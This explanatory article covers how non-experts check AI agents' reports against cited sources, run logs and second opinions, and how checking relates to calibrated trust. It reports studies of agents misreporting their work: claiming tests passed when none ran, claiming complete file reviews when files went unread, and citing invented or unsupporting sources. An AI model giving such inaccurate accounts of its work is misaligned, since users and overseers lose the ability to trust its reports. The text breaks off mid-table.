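# How non-experts check AI agents' work against sources and logs, and whether checking calibrates their trust

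## What a non-expert can check, and what calibrated trust means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools such as a web browser, files or code to carry out a task in several steps. People ask agents to compare prices, summarise regulations or review documents, often in subjects they know little about, and then have to decide whether to act on the result. Someone who cannot judge an answer from its content can still compare it with the documents the agent cites, the record of what the agent did, or another agent's work. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how well people make these comparisons, and whether doing so brings people's trust closer to the agent's actual reliability.

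### Agents and the records they leave

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents in its 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model picks an action, such as opening a web page, uses the result to pick the next action, and eventually stops and writes to the user.

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, which search in parallel and return what they find. The lead agent combines their results, and another agent adds the citations. A handoff is the message in which one agent passes its result to the next. The user receives a final report, which contains the answer and some account of the work behind it, such as "I checked the official price list".

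A reader can check an agent's final report against two kinds of record. A source is a document or web page that supposedly supports a claim. A log is the step-by-step record of the agent's run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide to testing agents, calls the log a transcript (also a "trace" or "trajectory") and lists its contents as the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) split a web agent's log into steps, each containing what the agent observed on the page, its reasoning, its action, and the page's address. The 96 runs they analysed averaged about twelve steps and five pages.

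The observations and actions deserve more weight than the reasoning because they record what passed between the agent and its tools. The reasoning is text the model generated, and it may not reflect what led to the action.

### A museum pass

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave a web agent and twelve employees of a large technology company a question inspired by *AssistantBench* (2024), a collection of 214 realistic web tasks that take a person at least a few minutes. The question was how much two adults with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times in a year. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it.

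The real aquarium charged different prices on different days and had a separate rate for Washington residents, so several answers were defensible. A simpler example, with an invented museum and prices, has only one correct answer. An adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket costs $25, children under three get in free, and an annual family pass costs $280. The agent finds every price except the child's. It guesses $30 and gives the saving as $160 in its final report.

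| | Museum's prices | Agent's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults | $80 | $80 |
| Child of 5 | $25 | $30 (a guess) |
| Child of 2 | free | free |
| One visit | $105 | $110 |
| Four visits | $420 | $440 |
| Annual pass | $280 | $280 |
| Saving with the pass | $140 | $160 |

The agent correctly advises buying the pass but gives the wrong amount. A reader can't spot the error from "$160" alone, because the arithmetic is correct for the figures used and $30 is a believable price for a child's ticket.

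### The non-expert's position

Someone who works at the museum's ticket desk would notice the mistake as soon as she saw the child price, because she knows what a child pays. An expert checks an answer by comparing it with what she already knows. The family doesn't have the knowledge to do this.

An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the question, whether or not they know about AI. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *EUCA*, a framework for explaining AI systems to their users, that people without technical knowledge of AI may be laypeople or experts in their own field, such as doctors and judges. A doctor who knows nothing about language models can still reject a wrong dose, and an engineer who builds agents may not know whether an answer about inheritance tax is correct.

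People catch some errors just by reading. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT. Of those who had come across such statements, 58% named poor content as the main giveaway, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. But the survey could only cover errors that somebody noticed. Of all respondents, 14% were unsure whether they had come across any, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Such a reader would probably miss an error like the $30 ticket.

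### Three comparisons

A non-expert can compare one record with another. This takes patience and some reading skill, but much less knowledge of the subject.

When an agent cites a page for a claim, the user can open the page and look for the claim. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" that arises when a model gives no sources, so the user cannot easily verify the answer and has to trust it. Citations lower this barrier but don't remove it, because the model still gathers and condenses the material and may misrepresent it. The user can catch this by comparing the claim with the page.

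Comparing a claim with its source doesn't show whether the source itself is correct, current or complete. For research agents, Anthropic lists separate tests for whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the answer covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. The comparison addresses only the first. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research agent preferred content farms, sites that produce pages to rank well in search engines, to academic papers and other authoritative sources, so a claim could match its source exactly and still rest on poor evidence. For some facts, though, a match with the right source is nearly enough to show that the claim is correct. A museum's own current price list, for example, is about the best evidence of a ticket price.

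A failed comparison also doesn't prove a claim false, because the claim may be true even if the cited page does not support it. A citation that nobody opens is weak evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources seemed to help people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even where the support was weak.

A user can check a statement in an agent's report by looking in the log for the step that would make it true. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass." Its log held twelve actions, all of which read or searched files, and none ran a test. A user can see this without judging the code, but does need to know roughly what running a test looks like in a log.

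*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a statement in an agent's final report describing work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. The researchers gave file-review tasks to twelve models in use in 2026. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file it was assigned, and in 80.4% of those runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Their criterion deliberately excludes whether the delivered work is correct.

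A report that matches its log therefore establishes that a step took place, but not that the step achieved what the report claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a software plugin in isolation with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, whose log may end with a message that the flight is booked even though the booking database contains no reservation. The text in a log can also be wrong. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues believed a log that said the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart, when it had added only two.

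A user can check one agent's answer by putting the same question to a second agent. If the answers conflict, and both agents understood the question the same way, at least one answer is wrong. A user who doesn't know the subject can notice the conflict, but can't tell from it which answer, if either, is right.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer, so a second opinion is better taken from a different company's model.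 Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined fifty answers per question from models of the older gpt-4.1 family and found that a model's agreement with itself predicted correctness only weakly. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Subagents in a multi-agent system usually work on different parts of the task, so the user may have no second answer to compare. The user can still compare a subagent's handoff with the final report to see whether the lead agent passed on what it received, but this does not show that the subagent was right. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

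None of the three comparisons proves an answer true, because each tests one record against another, and both records can contain the same error. If the museum had raised its prices last week without updating its website, an agent that copied the old price would pass all three checks. The claim would match the page, the log would show that the agent opened the page, and a second agent would very likely read the same page and agree.

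### Trust, reliance and calibration

If checks leave some uncertainty in every case, the user needs a sense of how far to believe the agent. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the most influential account of this kind of trust, based on systems such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See write that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

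For a user looking at an agent's answer, it is enough to define trust more narrowly, as her belief about how likely the agent is to be right. Reliance is whether she accepts, changes or rejects the answer.

How much people trust a source can differ from how much they use it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from AI and from people. One student said of AI, "It's terrible at math", but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them, partly for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are enough to show that a drop in trust on a questionnaire need not mean that people accept fewer wrong answers.

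*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A family reading the museum report would overrely on the agent if it wrote a saving of $160 into its budget, and underrely on it if it dismissed the whole report and bought day tickets for all four visits, which would cost $140 more than necessary. Raees and Papangelis also note that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without distinguishing good advice from bad, and they do not count this as appropriate reliance.

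Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. If an agent gets 80% of price comparisons right, a user who expects about eight correct answers in ten has calibrated trust. A user who expects ten overtrusts the agent, and one who expects five distrusts it. Both errors caused problems with older machines. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the ship's automated navigation failed, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

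Calibrated trust does not protect users from individual errors. A user who correctly expects eight of ten answers to be right, and accepts all ten, still accepts two wrong ones. To reject those two, she needs a way to identify them, which is the purpose of checking.

An overall match between trust and reliability can also hide large differences between tasks. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. An agent might be right 95% of the time about opening hours and 65% of the time about prices collected from several pages. A user who expects 80% on both would trust it too little on opening hours and too much on prices. Lee and See also use the term specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. In the museum task, the agent's addition was reliable but its search for prices was not,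 so a single level of trust for the whole report would fit neither.

One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents trusted ChatGPT's information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", and 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. The stakes do not change how often ChatGPT is right, so at most one of these figures can be calibrated for the same kind of question. The stakes can reasonably change reliance, meaning how sure users need to be before they act and how much they check first, though few people check systematically.

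## Choosing which claims to check

An agent's report can contain dozens of claims, and checking them all might take a user longer than doing the task herself. To decide which claims to check, she can compare the time each check would take with the harm an error in that claim would cause.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

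p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong. The detection rate, d, is the chance that this person, making this check, will notice an error if there is one. L is what she would lose by acting on the error, and c is what she spends on the check, mostly time.

Suppose two claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and comparing either with its source would reveal an error 60% of the time. If acting on an error in the first claim would cost $200, checking it is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $200 = $12. If acting on an error in the second would cost $20, checking it is worth $1.20. Each check takes five minutes, which costs $2.50 if the user's time is worth $30 an hour, so she should check the first claim and skip the second. At these rates, a check is worthwhile only when acting on the error would cost more than about $42.

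Nobody knows p this precisely, but a rough guess is often enough. A user who estimated p at 5% or 20% would make the same two decisions.

The detection rate depends on the person as well as the check. Almost anyone can compare a ticket price with a price list, but someone without legal training may miss most errors when checking whether a court judgment supports a claim. If d falls to 0.1, checking the $200 claim is worth only $2, which is less than the value of the time it takes. The claim is still no safer to act on, so she would do better to find a check she can do well, ask someone who knows the subject, or leave the claim out of her decision.

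The rule also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who has to redo the task after catching a mistake. They multiply the stakes by the chance that she gets it right herself, then subtract the cost of redoing it. If she would find the correct figure 75% of the time and redoing the task costs $10, checking the $200 claim is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.75 × $200 − $10) = $8.40 instead of $12. Real checks also produce false alarms, which the model leaves out. If she rejects 10% of correct claims, at a cost of $20 each, the value of the check falls by another $1.80.

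In this model, a small difference in skill at catching errors can make a worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked. This may be sensible for her, since she and her employer can face different losses. A worker who would bear only $20 of a $200 loss has no reason of her own to spend five minutes checking.

### Overreliance as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a strategic choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task, including checking the AI, against what they expect to gain. Researchers have often attributed overreliance to cognitive bias or misplaced trust instead.

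They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong exits with the path, because following a line is much less work than solving a maze of that size. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to follow, and people accepted more wrong exits with it than with the drawing. In one version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw that version, and none of them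 accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct maze earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

In terms of the rule, a clearer path lowered c and probably raised d, and the larger bonus raised L. The mazes were a favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake and participants had practised with feedback. But a wrong claim in an agent's report may cite a page that looks sound.

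Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that overreliance doesn't even require a mistaken belief about the AI. They consider a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are and wants to maximise her reward minus her effort. She accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

where P is the chance of being right, λ the cost of her effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose thinking costs her 2 cents' worth of effort, and a correct answer is worth 10 cents more than a wrong one. She should then accept the AI's answer unless she is more than 20 percentage points more accurate than it is. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and she still accepts answers that she could have improved. If this is why people skip checks, correcting their trust will not be enough to make them check more.

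### How many claims to check

Sometimes a user cares about the report as a whole, for example because she is about to pass it on to a colleague. She can then check a random sample of its claims. If a share e of the claims is wrong, each random check reveals an error with probability d × e. The chance that n checks reveal at least one error is

1 − (1 − de)ⁿ

The table gives the results for a report in which 11% of the claims are wrong.

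| Random checks | Every error noticed (d = 1) | 60% of errors noticed (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 29% |
| 10 | 69% | 49% |
| 26 | 95% | 83% |
| 44 | 99% | 95% |

Five checks will miss the problem more often than not, even if the checker never overlooks an error. The formula assumes a very long report. The odds of finding an error are slightly better in a short one, because she doesn't check the same claim twice. If two of 18 claims are wrong, five perfect checks find at least one error 49% of the time.

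The sample of claims has to be random. Checking only the first five could miss errors concentrated in a later part of the report that relies on one bad source. The reader can number the claims and use a random-number generator to pick which ones to check.

If n random checks turn up no errors, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit of 3/n for the share of wrong claims. The rule assumes the user notices every error in the claims they check. A report with a share e of wrong claims then passes n checks with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 5% when e is 3/n. The limit is 10% after 30 clean checks and 30% after ten (26% by the exact calculation), so a report with a quarter of its claims wrong could still pass ten checks. If the user notices only 60% of errors, the limit after 30 clean checks rises to about 17%.

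A clean sample therefore rules out a very bad report, but not a moderately bad one. The 5% is the chance that a report right at the limit would pass, not the chance that this report is worse than the limit. Comparing claims with the source will never catch some errors, such as an outdated price on the museum's own website, however many claims she compares.

### Random checks and targeted checks

In a hypothetical report with 40 claims, the only error would change the user's decision. If she checks four claims at random, she has a 10% chance of including the wrong one. Checking that claim reveals the error 60% of the time (d = 0.6), so she finds the error 6% of the time. If she can instead pick out the four claims her decision depends on, she finds it 60% of the time.

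She can find those claims by asking how wrong each one would have to be to change what she does. In the museum example, four visits would cost the two adults alone $320, so the $280 pass is worth buying whatever the child price is. She needs to check the guessed child price only if the family needs to know the exact saving.

The assumptions matter more. If the pass covers only one adult, the comparison changes. At the museum's real prices, a visit costs $105, so the pass saves the family money if they go at least three times but loses them $70 if they go only twice. The family can check the terms of the pass in a minute, and they can judge better than any agent how often they are likely to go.

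Items that the agent could not find deserve attention because a guessed price is much more likely to be wrong than one copied from a price list. The agent may not identify its guesses in the final report, just as most agents in the overclaiming study did not admit to leaving files unread.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) similarly recommends that students focus their checking on the known failures of each tool and task. It also recommends checking every AI-generated reference.

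Holstein and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that effort is more useful when people target it. They asked 180 people to classify distorted images within five minutes, with an AI's help. For each image, participants could accept the AI's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence per correct answer, with a 6-pence bonus for working it out themselves, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

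| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image cut reliance on the AI by about three quarters, but accuracy fell slightly. Many people in that group chose to "solve" an image, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus helped most on images where people usually did better than the AI. The overall differences are small, and classifying an image differs from checking a source. Still, the result suggests that a drop in reliance on the AI is a poor measure of whether a checking policy works.

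A user learns little about the rest of the report from targeted checks. If she checks the four shakiest claims and finds two wrong, she can't conclude that half the report is wrong. Someone who uses the same agent every week should also check a few claims at random to learn how often it is right in general.

### How often people check

People rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary near the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to such pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without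 one.

The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the result pages in April, after the searches, and recorded at most three sources for each Overview. The study also can't show that Overviews caused people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers accounted for query type and each person's habits.

A low click rate also doesn't prove that people are careless, because in many searches almost nothing depends on the answer. If an error would cost $1, and p and d are still 0.1 and 0.6, a check is worth 6 cents, or about seven seconds at $30 an hour. Few people can open a page and find the relevant sentence that quickly.

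Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy may rarely check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots and judge their accuracy, without mentioning the references. Hover and click rates on references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and the systems date from July 2025.

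People check more in experiments that make checking easy, but they aren't necessarily more selective about what they check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an older model. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and three of the six answers were wrong. Every page had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded which sites people opened. For every question, 82 participants opened at least one page outside AI tools. Another 63 never did, and the remaining 54 did so for only some of the questions.

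People were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Most of the variation came from differences between people. When asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions, about twice as many as opened outside pages for some questions but not others. Almost nobody started from the chatbot's own citations, which made up 1% of the non-AI pages people visited.

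Opening more of these pages also did not predict more correct answers. d was probably low because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study. A 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages name elephants as the first. A participant who looked up the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that agreed with it.

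People may check less than they say they do. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they always verify what ChatGPT tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they don't. Some who said they always verify also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically.

### What moves people to check

A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said their checking depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be for them. One described something close to the decision rule, saying they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when the answer was hard to judge from personal knowledge, and when it seemed illogical.

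The effect is weaker in experiments with real money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one of their five experiments, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. These participants asked for AI advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for participants with no money at stake. Their share of correct answers was also higher, at 16% compared with 11%.

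Participants could also answer "I don't know" without penalty. When money was at stake, people with access to the AI did so for 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people without access. So the stakes made people somewhat more careful, but not nearly careful enough for advice that was almost always wrong. The experiments do not show what people would do if they could lose $200 instead of ten cents.

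Prior trust had a clearer effect in Yazan and colleagues' study. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open non-AI pages. The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone, showing half the participants a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but in the researchers' statistical model it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. If that result holds up, a friendly tone affects how people interpret conflicting evidence more than whether they look for it.

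Signs of uncertainty can even discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and showed them answers from gpt-4o-mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each question had links and a search panel beside it. Participants who saw a diagram of how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning clicked on links an estimated 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 for those who saw no uncertainty information. The group with the diagram also searched the web less. Both groups answered about 65% of the questions correctly.

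The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge reliability instead of looking at outside sources. This is risky because language models are often confident when they are wrong. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly reduce clicking or searching, so the effect depends on the form of the cue.

Whether people check AI's work may also depend on what they see others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of people who can see how others use AI. Almost everyone came to verify when they could see others verifying, but checking collapsed when they could see others using AI without verifying. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the losses from overreliance. This seems to conflict with the maze studies, though the maze players worked alone, and the simulated people follow rules that the researchers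 wrote and that still need testing against records of real work.

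## Checking a claim against the document it cites

To check a claim against the document an agent cites for it, a user needs to confirm that the source exists, find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim, decide whether the source suits the purpose, and look for anything important that the answer left out. Finding and comparing passages usually takes little subject knowledge, but judging sources and noticing omissions take more.

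### Opening the source

The user clicks the link and checks that it leads to the page the agent named. Websites often move pages, so if the link fails, she can search for the page's title in quotation marks. She can also paste the address into the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and read any archived copy. If there is no copy, the agent may have invented the address.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied the same test to links from ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy, so those pages probably never existed, although some may have been real because the archive is incomplete. The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a separate set of questions,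 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine did not open, compared with 4% on mathematics.

Opening a link takes no subject knowledge, and a person may do it better than a program because many academic publishers block automated visits. Almost all the pages that blocked the researchers' link checker were live.

A missing source leaves the user without evidence, so she needs to look for another source or leave the claim out of her decision.

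### Finding the passage

The quickest way to find a passage is the browser's search function (Ctrl+F, or Cmd+F on a Mac). The best search terms are ones the agent is unlikely to have reworded, such as a name, date or number. A number may need a second search in a different format, since "1,500" may appear as "1500" in the source.

The search function misses text inside images, scanned documents and closed sections of a page. Suppose the museum from the earlier example lists its child price under a second tab, which the agent never opened. A search for "child" finds nothing until the user clicks that tab.

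The passage may also be on a different page from the one the user opened first. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that Google's AI Overviews cite a median of eight sources each, so a user who doesn't find the claim in one source may have to try several others.

Subject knowledge starts to matter when the source uses technical terms. A reader looking for "heart attack" in a medical paper may not know to search for "myocardial infarction". She can ask the agent for the exact sentence it relied on, but then has to check that the sentence is in the paper, because models sometimes invent quotations.

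If she still can't find the passage, she should treat the claim as unsupported, not as false.

### Comparing the passage with the claim

The user now compares the two texts, checking numbers and units, dates, scope (which people, places or cases the statement covers) and qualifications such as "may", "up to" or "on average".

One AI Overview collected by Xu and colleagues described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to a page it cited, the spacecraft would not "even go into lunar orbit" but would loop around the Moon. Any careful reader could catch this contradiction. If the page had only used the term "free-return trajectory", the reader would have needed to know that this is not an orbit.

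Another Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the approximate end of the 2026 Oscars. One source mentioned that time, but for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only the usual length of the show. The researchers counted this as vague support. The estimate may be good enough for someone planning an evening, but the sources do not confirm it.

Some claims don't appear in any source because the agent calculated them, like the $160 saving in the museum example. To check the saving, the user has to check the figures behind it and repeat the calculation. The cited price page lists $25 for a child, not the $30 the agent reported, but the other prices match. With the correct child price, the pass saves $140. The user didn't need to know anything about museum prices beforehand to correct the agent.

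Statistical claims can be harder to compare with their sources. An agent might write that a drug "halves the risk" of a disease when its source reports a fall from two cases per thousand people to one. The claim is accurate, but a reader who isn't used to such figures may reject it, or may accept it and imagine a much larger benefit.

### Judging whether the source is suitable

Even when a claim matches the cited passage, the user still has to judge the source. Zhang (2026) explains in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* that professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source by lateral reading, which means searching beyond the page. The publisher controls the page's design and "About us" text, so these are weak evidence of quality. It is more useful to find out who runs and funds the site and whether independent sources report the same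 fact.

Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim. A museum's website is excellent evidence of its ticket prices but poor evidence that the museum is the best in the city.

Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references from nine chatbots with a common checklist covering currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, each on a scale from 1 to 4. One social media post got the top score for currency and relevance but the lowest for authority. Mistral's references had the second-highest average for relevance (3.48) and the lowest for authority (2.36), while Qwen's had the second-highest for authority (3.22) and the lowest for relevance (2.03). A page that is relevant to the question may therefore lack authority, and vice versa.

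Users can't count on the AI to weigh sources by their reliability. Axios reported in *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) that testers found Google's AI search features gave forum threads and social media posts much the same weight as medical institutions and peer-reviewed studies.

A non-expert can look up a publisher without help, but may not know what else to ask. For example, she may not realise that a higher court could have overturned the judgment she is reading. AI systems also have trouble choosing what to ask. Zhang helped run a competition in which systems wrote questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article. Experts had written their own questions and weighted them by importance, and the best system covered only about a third of them. Finding documents that answered a good question was much easier.

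A credible source also doesn't guarantee an accurate citation. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.05) between the credibility of an Overview's sources and how well they supported its claims. Even when a page comes from a respected newspaper, readers need to read the cited passage to check whether it supports the claim.

### Looking for what the answer left out

Exceptions often appear near the passage the agent used. The user should read the paragraphs before and after it, along with any notes under a table, and can search the page for words such as "except", "unless" and "only".

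Suppose a note under the museum's prices reads "Annual passes are not valid in August", and the family plans two of its four visits for that month. They would pay $280 for the pass and $210 for the two August visits, a total of $490. Day tickets for all four visits would cost $420. Even if the agent had got every price right, its advice to buy the pass would cost the family an extra $70.

This part of the check works best when the exception concerns the user's plans, which she knows better than the agent does. It works less well when she needs expertise to see why an exception matters. It cannot work when the page leaves out the important fact, such as when an old tax guide doesn't mention a new law.

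### Five kinds of mismatch

The table gives an example of each main kind of mismatch. The first two are real. Rao and colleagues recount that a court sanctioned a New York lawyer in 2023 for submitting a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The Coachella claim comes from an AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data. The museum examples are hypothetical.

| Mismatch | Example | How a user can notice it |
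|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a court case that never took place | She searches for the case and finds nothing |
| Real source that does not support the claim | An answer names AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but the cited pages name only other sellers | She searches the pages for "AXS" |
| Overstated claim | The museum offers members "up to 20% off" in its café, and the answer promises 20% off | She compares the qualifications |
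| Outdated page | The answer gives this year's ticket price but cites last year's price list | She looks for a date on the page |
| True sentence used to answer a different question | A family asks if it can bring food, and the answer cites a rule that allows school groups to bring packed lunches | She checks whom the rule covers |

A source that doesn't support a claim may not mention it, or may contradict it, as the museum's price page contradicts the $30 child ticket. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error than an omission. Search Engine Land reported that Google's AI answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to that organisation's website.

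A user can easily miss that a true sentence answers a different question from the one she asked, because its words match the words on the page. Her one advantage is that she knows what she asked. She can reread her question before looking at the passage, and check the heading above it to see what the passage covers.

### How often citations fail

In November 2026, news outlets reported that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support in the cited sources (e.g., Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*). The figure comes from a study by Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. In total, 11.0% of claims lacked support: no cited page mentioned the claim in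 7.0% of cases, a cited page contradicted it in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other in 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true failure rate may be lower. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which made up 14% of the references. If those pages supported every failed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather and school closures also failed only because the pages had changed before the researchers saved them. But the test was also lenient, because a claim passed if any cited page supported it, even vaguely. A reader who opens only one page will often find less support.

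Most answers can contain an unsupported claim even when few claims are unsupported. A typical Overview contained 12 claims, and 58% of Overviews had at least one without support. The AI company Oumi judged whole answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers Oumi examined, compared with 37% for an earlier version of Google's model. Google objected that Oumi's test questions did not reflect what people search for, but Xu and colleagues used real trending searches and found a similar share of answers with a problem.

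Oumi's figure covers only correct answers, so it shows how often a correct answer lacks full support from its sources. The share of failed citations is therefore not the same as p, the chance that a claim is wrong. A user who uses 11% as p in the decision rule from the previous section will probably overestimate the value of checking.

Research agents that write long reports do much worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations on a set of 130 research questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A language model judged topic and support. The table shows six of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

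| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
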